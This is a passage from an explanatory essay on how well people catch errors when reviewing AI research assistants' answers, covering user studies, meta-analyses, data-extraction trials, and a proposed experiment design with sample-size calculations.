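| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

When the answer was wrong, the flowchart led to the fewest correct verdicts (9 of 23) and the specification to the most (15 of 23), with the third format in between (12 of 23). The specification also took the longest. Each format had its own tasks, so some of the gap may come from the tasks.

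When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart shows the reader those steps, while a specification lists requirements and directs attention to whether the answer meets them. But participants also found the specification hard to follow without the process behind it, and they went back to the full trace twice as often as they did with the flowchart.

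Others accepted a wrong answer because they could see evidence for it, as the physician might have done with the four passages about drug A.

### Faster checks, but no fewer missed errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking a requirement opened the relevant text or screenshot with the important part highlighted. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent could not confirm it, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain trace. An agent running GPT-5 produced all the answers, and half of them were wrong.

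The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which puts effects measured in seconds, percentages and ratings on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual results vary), with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative g for time means people were faster.

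For example, when people missed an error, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the plain trace and 4.82 with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 1.34, so the difference of 1.18 is 0.88 standard deviations. The correction reduces this to 0.85.

| Measure | Plain trace | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
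| Correct verdicts on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence when people accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

People saved about 12 seconds across all answers (g = −0.29). The larger time saving, −0.65, covers only the errors they caught.

The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with both the plain trace and the new interface, so the new interface didn't help them catch more errors. The whole gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had rejected when using the plain trace.

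With the plain trace, people were clearly less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but with the new interface they were about equally sure of both. Their confidence therefore no longer helped identify the errors they had missed. The study was small and its intervals were wide, so the result needs repeating with more people, but it suggests that asking reviewers how sure they are may not be a good way to find those errors.

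The ticks may be part of the cause, as the researchers suggest. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own trace, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, it got a green tick. A tick beside "counts people in European trials" would have shown the physician only that the assistant had recorded that requirement as met, whereas the count "6 rows, 3 trials" comes from the data.

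### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The evidence on sources is better. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight difficult questions each, all with two possible answers, along with answers from an imaginary assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation supporting it, links to three sources, both, or neither. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

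| Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases. When Theta was wrong, people did best when they saw sources but no explanation, although more than two-thirds of them still gave the wrong answer.

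Including the explanation could still help if the assistant is right often enough. By these figures, people would give more right answers with both the explanation and the sources than with the sources alone if Theta were right more than about 57% of the time. If it were right 90% of the time, they would score about 74% with both and 69% with sources only, but anyone who accepted every answer would score 90%. This calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate assistant the same way, which they probably wouldn't. Still, the best design depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm its errors do.

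Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. More careful participants may have clicked more, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Several participants also said that an answer seemed more credible just because it had links to sources. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, even though most participants were still wrong. Theta's sources were real and relevant, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support.

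People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. The contradictions arose by chance and in only three questions, so other features of those questions may explain some of the difference.

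A research assistant could make such contradictions easier to see. For example, it could show "No liver injury in completed trials" beside "3 trials, 2 with passages," which nearly contradicts it.

People can also trust a model less without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an answer about research papers with its evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less than with the ordinary interface, but they relied on its output about as much and were just as confident. A designer who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that the interface had made people more careful. Time pressure may have contributed to the continued reliance, since several participants did little editing.

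### Looking at steps and changing them

A reasonable reply is that most of these participants could only look at the system's work. Theta's users could open a link but not ask for another search. In the second and third Magentic-UI studies, participants judged finished work, and several wanted to change a requirement or an assumption and have the agent act on it. A physician who can edit the SQL can test the answer in a way none of them could, by removing the join and seeing the result change from 850 to 350.

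Participants in the first Magentic-UI study could edit the plan and intervene, but about half of their attempts still failed, which counts against the reply. The most direct test is *Plan-Then-Execute* by He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025). An agent running GPT-3.5, now a very old model, handled six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some of the 248 participants could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. Some could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent worked. One group could do both and another could do neither.

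The table shows how often the outcome was correct overall and on three of the tasks.

| What the user controlled | All six tasks | Currency exchange | Alarm | Trip to Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 0% | 95% | 6% |
| The plan | 47% | 10% | 75% | 3% |
| The actions | 53% | 0% | 89% | 23% |
| Both | 56% | 13% | 82% | 22% |

Control helped when there was an error that the user could still fix. The plan for the currency task put two transactions into one step, and the agent missed one of them because it could take only one action per step. Users could fix this by splitting the step, but only before the agent started. For the trip, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so control over its actions helped.

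In the alarm task, editing made a good plan worse. The success rate fell from 95% to 75%, which means that the editors spoiled about 21% of the runs that would have succeeded, or more if they also repaired any of the agent's few failures. This is one task with an unfamiliar editor, but it shows that reviewers can spoil a large share of correct items.

Editing didn't make people's trust more accurate either. He and colleagues counted how often participants trusted a good plan or distrusted a flawed one, and found they did so 50% or 51% of the time in all four groups. On the three tasks that began with flawed plans, the figure was 27% or lower in every group, apparently because the plans were clear and looked plausible. People who could edit the plan were less confident in it, unlike users of the new Magentic-UI interface, but their doubts did not match the plan's quality. Those involved in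 both stages also reported a heavier mental workload.

The reply is partly right. Editing lets people repair an error, but they must notice it first, and a plausible plan gives them little reason to look. However, He and colleagues' participants edited a plan without seeing what it would do. One participant suggested alternating between planning and testing, which is how people work with SQL, where a query returns its rows in seconds. The SQL experiments suggest that people repair more errors when they can change individual steps. FootprintRAG's trust ratings were high, but none of these experiments has shown that rerunning and editing makes confidence a better guide to accuracy.

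### Better than a person, worse than the better of the two

Even if checking helps, the physician and the assistant together may do worse than one of them alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, December 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

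People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). A developer who tests an interface only against unaided experts could report a large benefit when the assistant alone would have done even better.

The result depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks:

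| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Showing people the AI's explanation or confidence made no significant difference.

These experiments mostly predate current language models, and about 85% of the results come from tasks where people chose from fixed options. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision. Reviewing a query and a set of passages takes longer and is more open-ended, so the averages may not apply to it.

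The pattern still suggests how to divide the work on drug A. The physician is probably better than the model at deciding whether raised liver enzymes count as liver injury, and should make the final decision on that. A current model is probably better at spotting a faulty join, so letting a physician who can't read SQL overrule it could lower accuracy. Only three of the 106 experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task. The average effect in those three was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

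### What might make people check

One remedy is to ask for the expert's own estimate before showing the answer. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can continue. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such designs have reduced over-reliance in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations. But it also cites a study of 373 people in which three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk.

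For drug A, a rough guess might not help, because 1,150 looks plausible. Asking the physician which trials they expect and how large they are would be better. A physician who writes down trials of 100, 200 and 50 people will see that they can't add up to 1,150.

The prompt can also be about the assistant's plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions before judging a draft. Others considered what would happen if a key step changed, or did both exercises. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to mental workload. Doing both was no improvement. Participants found the what-if exercise more helpful, so designers who followed their preferences would have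 chosen the less effective option.

This is the most useful result here for a research assistant, because an unstated assumption put T4 in the total. However, the result is about writing, and a physician who gets the same questions every day may start answering them without thinking.

An assistant could instead argue against its own answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and maths problems too hard for most of them to solve, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong. There were 25 people in each group. The published scores imply these rates of acceptance:

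| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Only arguments both for and against an answer clearly reduced people's acceptance of wrong answers. Overall accuracy was no higher than with the model's reasoning (60.4% in both groups), so the advantage matters mainly when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, as it is for a count of liver injuries. But an assistant that never found the T3 report could not cite it as an argument against "no liver injury".

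Highlighting uncertain steps has less support. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." can make people less likely to accept wrong answers, depending on the wording. But displays of confidence made no significant difference in the meta-analysis. Palod and colleagues also cite an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy without improving their decisions. Highlights could draw attention away from a faulty join to which the model assigned high confidence.

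Showing what the search did not find seems more promising. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies asked for it repeatedly, and one ranked the specification first because only it showed what the agent had failed to find. But the final interface included this information, and people missed as many errors as before. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did not test it separately, so it may have helped while something else, such as the green ticks, did harm.

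None of these studies tested whether planting known errors makes reviewers more careful. The closest evidence is about feedback. Planted errors would provide feedback because the system already has the right answer on record and can show it straight after the review. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions where participants learned the correct answers.

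In studies that gave explanations without this feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). In studies that gave both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the interval includes zero. None of the studies varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the results.

When the user is a physician, planted errors are safest in practice questions, where they can't affect a real answer. The practice questions should also include correct queries. Otherwise, people may learn to find fault with everything and make more correct answers wrong.

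None of these experiments varied the number of items per reviewer, so the case for limiting how much one person reviews is also indirect. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that people may accept an output without checking it when a task demands more time and attention than they have. This is consistent with the first Magentic-UI study, where participants supervising three tasks at once left traces unread.

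The effort each check takes may matter as much as the number of checks. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task. A physician who has to read 40 passages to confirm "no liver injury" might as well search the reports without the assistant, but seeing that T3 has no passage takes only a few seconds.

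## Testing whether the interface improves the answers

None of the experiments so far tested the whole interface. Some compared one interface with another but not with the model alone, others showed people only wrong queries, and few recorded how often reviewers introduced errors into something that was correct. A team that has built an assistant like the physician's could run a better test with a fairly simple design, but it would need more participants than most of these studies had.

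### Four conditions

The team gives the same questions and the same model outputs to every condition.

| Condition | What the reviewer can do | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | There is no reviewer | The accuracy that review has to beat |
| Answer only | Read the final answer | Whether a reviewer helps at all |
| Visible steps | Also read the assumptions, query, rows and passages | Whether seeing the steps helps |
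| Editable steps | Also change a step and rerun the rest | Whether editing helps |

Reviewers in all three groups should be able to submit a corrected answer and consult outside sources, such as a trial registry. Otherwise the answer-only group could not correct any answers, and the study design would determine the result.

Teams often leave out the model-alone condition, though it is easy to run. It should be the best system the team could run without a person, including a second model call that checks the query. If reviewers can't beat that system, the interface isn't making the answers more accurate, though it may still be pleasant to use.

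The reviewers should be domain experts randomly assigned to groups, and each should get the questions in a random order. Ipeirotis and Zheng gave everyone the same 12 questions in the same order, so they couldn't separate the effect of practice from differences in difficulty between earlier and later questions.

### Establishing the right answers

The questions should come from the experts' own work, and the people who determine the correct answers should not see the assistant's answers. One wrong answer in the key can noticeably change the result. Ipeirotis and Zheng asked participants which country's citizens had the lowest purchasing power, but first graded the responses against the answer to a different question, about the lowest inflation rate. Correcting the key changed nine responses from fail to pass, seven of them in the group that wrote SQL by hand, and one from pass to fail. Without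 the correction, the gap between the groups would have been 13 to 15 points instead of 18.

Two careful people may still leave errors after checking each other's work. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 100 participants copy data from reports of clinical trials. The error rate, counted by study, was 60–65% before cross-checking and 40–45% after. A third person should therefore settle disagreements.

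*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) describes a planned study using Claude Sonnet 4.6, in which an adjudicator won't know which answers came from the AI-assisted team. But the adjudicator will check only the items on which the two teams disagree, so if both make the same mistake, it will go unnoticed. Also checking a random sample of the items on which they agree would show how common such mistakes are.

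Some questions have several right answers. *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (Chen, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the 133 test questions for LinkedIn's internal text-to-SQL assistant have more than one valid response. Grading also needs to tolerate some small differences. When Microsoft (2026) graded its own text-to-SQL agents, it ignored capitalisation and small rounding differences, but it required every expected row to match a separate row in the result so that duplicates were handled correctly.

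### Planting one error at a time

The assistant's original answer about drug A contained several errors, so if a reviewer had rejected it, the team wouldn't have known which error the reviewer had noticed. A test should therefore use several versions of the answer, each with one error in a different step. The correct answer is 350 people and two cases of liver injury.

| Step | Planted error | Resulting answer |
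|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | Includes trials that are still recruiting | 500 people, two cases |
| SQL | Counts each trial once per European site | 850 people, two cases |
| Retrieval | Leaves out the T3 report | 350 people, no liver injury |
| Synthesis | Misreads the T3 passage | 350 people, one case |

After planting an error, the team should rerun every later step. Otherwise, the displayed assumption might include T4 while the query still leaves it out, and that mismatch would be a clue that a real misunderstanding wouldn't provide. The most realistic errors to plant come from the assistant's own logs.

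For each question, some reviewers should see a correct answer and others a faulty one. Otherwise, one kind of error could seem harder to spot than it is just because it appeared in the answer to a hard question. Most of the answers should be correct, including the first few, because reviewers who see an error right away will be more suspicious than ordinary users.

In the experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Pooling the two groups would have hidden most of the difference between them, so the team should report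 results separately by experience with the subject and by experience with SQL.

Planted errors can test an automatic checker too. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), researchers put deliberate mistakes into a table of data from ten sources and asked a language model to check it. The model accepted nine of the ten wrong publication dates. It also missed two swapped columns and two swapped rows, and cited page numbers as the source of the wrong data in those cells. When a checker approves an entry and cites a page, the citation is therefore weak evidence that the entry matches the page.

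### What to measure

**Final accuracy** is the share of all questions with a correct submitted answer. Skipped and unfinished questions count as incorrect, since leaving them out can make an interface look better than it is.

**Errors caught** is the share of faulty answers in which the reviewer identifies the fault. Rejecting an answer for the wrong reason doesn't count. The team should also record how many of the caught errors the reviewer repairs.

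**Correct items spoiled** is the share of the model's correct answers that are wrong after review. Measuring this requires the software to save every version between the model's first output and the submitted answer, which Ipeirotis and Zheng's system did not do.

**Time** runs from when the question appears to when the reviewer submits an answer. It measures the burden on the reviewer, but it is a poor sign of how carefully they checked. In Ipeirotis and Zheng's study, people using generated SQL spent an average of 456 seconds on questions they answered incorrectly and 374 on those they answered correctly, perhaps because they got stuck on the hard ones.

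Evaluations need to average people's confidence separately for right and wrong answers. If an interface raises both averages equally, people feel surer, but their confidence is no better a guide to which answers need rechecking.

Suppose reviewers check 100 queries, 20 of them wrong. They catch 12 of the wrong ones and repair all 12, but they introduce errors into 4 of the 80 correct ones.

| Before review | Queries | Right after review | Wrong after review |
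|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 88 | 12 |

Accuracy rose from 80% to 88%. The reviewers caught 60% of the errors and spoiled 5% of the correct queries. If they had repaired only 4 of the 12 errors they caught, accuracy would have stayed at 80%, because they also spoiled 4 correct queries.

The gain also depends on how many errors the team planted, so the team should put the measured rates of repaired errors and spoiled queries into the earlier condition for when review helps. If experts repair 60% of errors and spoil 5% of correct queries, review improves accuracy only if the assistant alone is right less than about 92% of the time.

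Overall accuracy can barely change even when many individual decisions do. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* cites an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. The accuracy of their biopsy recommendations was 69.8% before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% after. Such a small difference could mean that the AI changed nobody's mind, or that it caused about as many mistakes as it corrected. The paper recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting changes both from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

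Ratings of trust or control can't replace these measures. A reviewer who misses an error won't lower their rating because of it. The reviewers in the table left 12 wrong queries in the set, and they presumably trusted those about as much as the others they approved. Ratings of control don't separate helpful edits from harmful ones, since reviewers exercised as much control when they spoiled the four correct queries as when they repaired wrong ones. The ratings are still worth collecting alongside the accuracy figures because people may not use an interface they dislike.

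### How many people the test needs

Suppose the team wants to be able to detect a difference as large as the one between generated and hand-written SQL, 46% correct against 64%. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the difference is real, the test has an 80% chance of finding it, and if there is no difference, it has a 5% chance of reporting one anyway. The number of independent answers needed in each group is

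n = [1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.46, p₂ is 0.64 and p̄ is their average, 0.55. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The two square roots measure how much the results would vary by chance, first if the groups were the same and then if they differed as expected. They come to 0.704 and 0.692, so the top of the fraction is (1.379 + 0.581)², or about 3.84, and the bottom is 0.18², or 0.0324. Dividing gives 118.6, which rounds up to 119 answers per group.

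That would be ten people answering 12 questions each, if the answers were independent. But a careful reviewer tends to do well on most questions and a careless one badly, so 12 answers from one person carry less information than 12 answers from different people. The design effect corrects for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's answers. With m = 12 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2. The team needs 119 × 3.2 ≈ 381 answers per group, and 381 ÷ 12 is 31.7, so 32 people per group.

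Under the same assumption, the 120 answers that Ipeirotis and Zheng had from ten people in each group were equivalent to only about 38 independent ones. It isn't surprising, then, that an 18-point gap left the researchers unsure, even though 120 answers per group looks like just enough.

Asking each person more questions helps little. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, one person's 12 answers are worth 3.75 independent answers, and 100 answers would be worth 4.8. No number of questions would raise this above 5, so the team would need at least 24 people per group. The correlation is a guess until someone runs a pilot. If it were 0.1, 21 people per group answering 12 questions each would be enough.

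The model-alone condition needs no reviewers, so the whole test needs 96 people in three groups. That number assumes the team chooses one main comparison in advance, such as visible steps against editable ones. Testing every pair of conditions would raise the chance of a false positive, and correcting for that would require more people.

Detecting smaller effects requires much larger samples. For a difference between 80% and 88%, as in the table above, the same calculation gives 329 independent answers per group, or 88 people. Letting each person use several interfaces can reduce the number of people needed, because each person's general skill then affects both sides of the comparison equally. But someone who has learned from the editable version to look for repeated trials may keep doing so with the other interfaces.

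The test also needs many questions. The thyroid experiment had 20 operators but only five patients, so its result may not hold for other patients. The team should draw each person's 12 questions from a larger pool.

Comparing the four kinds of planted error would need an even bigger test. If a fifth of the answers are faulty, 32 people see about 77 faulty answers in total, or roughly 19 of each kind. When reviewers catch 12 of 20 errors, the 95% interval for the true catch rate runs from about 39% to 78%, even if all 20 checks are independent. A test with 32 people could show that an interface helps, but probably not that it helps more with SQL errors than with retrieval errors.

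### What companies report about their own assistants

LinkedIn has deployed an assistant that shows its steps. It sits beside the company's SQL editor and displays the generated query with comments, an explanation, the tables it used and a list of assumptions to verify. More than 300 people use it each week, and about 20% of them return the following week. In a third of the chats, the user pastes code from the assistant into the editor.

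These figures show that people find the assistant useful enough to try and that they paste its SQL elsewhere, but not whether the pasted queries were right or whether anyone corrected them first. The 20% return rate is just as hard to interpret. Some of the people who didn't return may have been disappointed, while others may need data only once a month.

In LinkedIn's survey, 39% of users called the queries very good or excellent, and 95% gave them at least a pass, defined in the survey as needing some changes. The company also had experts rate 124 answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and 53% scored 4 or 5. The survey figures are percentages of users and the expert figure is a percentage of answers to set questions, so comparing them can't show whether users were harsher than the experts.

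Even the expert score is too lenient here. Chen and colleagues at LinkedIn describe a score of 4 as close to correct, with minor faults such as a wrong date filter. The query that omitted the trial status condition, and so counted T4 in the drug A total, might well have scored 4. Wrong filters were the most common fault, affecting 24% of answers, while only 4% had a wrong join. The models were versions of GPT-4o, so the rates are out of date.

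OpenAI's internal data agent similarly summarises its assumptions and steps with each answer and links to the query results so that employees can check them, according to *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026). The company continuously tests whether quality has dropped by comparing the agent's results with those of queries written by hand. This is a good test of the model alone, but the post gives no figures on how often employees catch a wrong answer. The user count in the headline of VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees* doesn't measure this either. Microsoft reports about 75% accuracy for its agents, also without a reviewer.

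Surveys about checking are also limited, because they can't distinguish complacency from skimming only the passages that rarely go wrong. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, healthcare professionals who used AI to draft clinical notes said they verified 70% of the content on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, which could reflect either explanation.

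Usage logs can be more informative if they record what people do before accepting an answer, such as whether they opened the rows or changed the query. To measure accuracy, the team still has to take a random sample of accepted answers and have an expert work out each one from scratch. The sample should come from all accepted answers, not just those that drew complaints, because people don't report errors they haven't noticed.

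### People checking data that an AI extracted

The closest controlled evidence on domain experts comes from systematic reviews. In a step called data extraction, reviewers read each trial report and copy figures, such as the number of participants, into a table. An AI can fill in the table and a person can check it against the reports, much as the physician checks the passages about drug A. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in such reviews, warns that one wrong figure can corrupt the combined result without anyone noticing, and recommends that the AI supply a quotation or page reference for every value.

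The best of these studies, *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), compared people checking a Claude model's output with people doing all the extraction themselves. It took place inside six systematic reviews that were already under way, and the adjudicators did not know which method had produced which data.

| | AI, checked by a person | People only |
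|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. Missed items were the most common error with both methods, which fits the earlier evidence that omissions are hard to notice.

The published intervals understate the uncertainty in the two-point gain. They extend only about 0.6 points either side of each figure, roughly what 9,341 independent items would give. But the items came from 63 studies, and one confusing report can cause many errors, so the design effect applies here too. The safest conclusion is that checking the AI's work was faster than doing the work by hand and about as accurate.

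That comparison doesn't show how much the human check contributed. *Language models for data extraction and risk of bias assessment*, which covered 107 trials of complementary medicine, is more helpful because it also measured the models alone. Two models were each at least 95% accurate alone and at least 97% accurate with human help, so people seem to have improved slightly on the AI. Data extraction took 14.7 minutes instead of 86.9.

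Checking can still take most of the time. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, the model alone took 4.5 minutes per article, the model with human verification took 64.5, and people working by hand took about 240. Verification added an hour per article, though 98.2% of the extracted values were already correct. That much checking may be worthwhile for a figure that decides a treatment, but probably not for every column of the table.

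Some of the most encouraging results come from studies with very few participants. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, report that experts using the AI extracted data with 85% accuracy, compared with 80% without it, and took 26.9% less time. The study had sixteen participants, but only two did the extraction task. An earlier study of a related system, *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, also had two participants, who each extracted data from five studies by hand and corrected the AI's work on another five. If the correlation between one person's answers is again 0.2, two people can never provide more information than ten independent answers per condition.

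A randomised trial of this kind of checking was due to report in 2026. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes its plan. One group checks an AI's extractions, while the other uses the traditional method of having two people extract the same data. The trial measures how often group sizes and event counts are extracted correctly, the same kinds of figure as the 350 people and two liver injuries. No group uses the AI alone, so readers can learn how many errors people fixed and how many they introduced only if the team also publishes the AI's unchecked answers.
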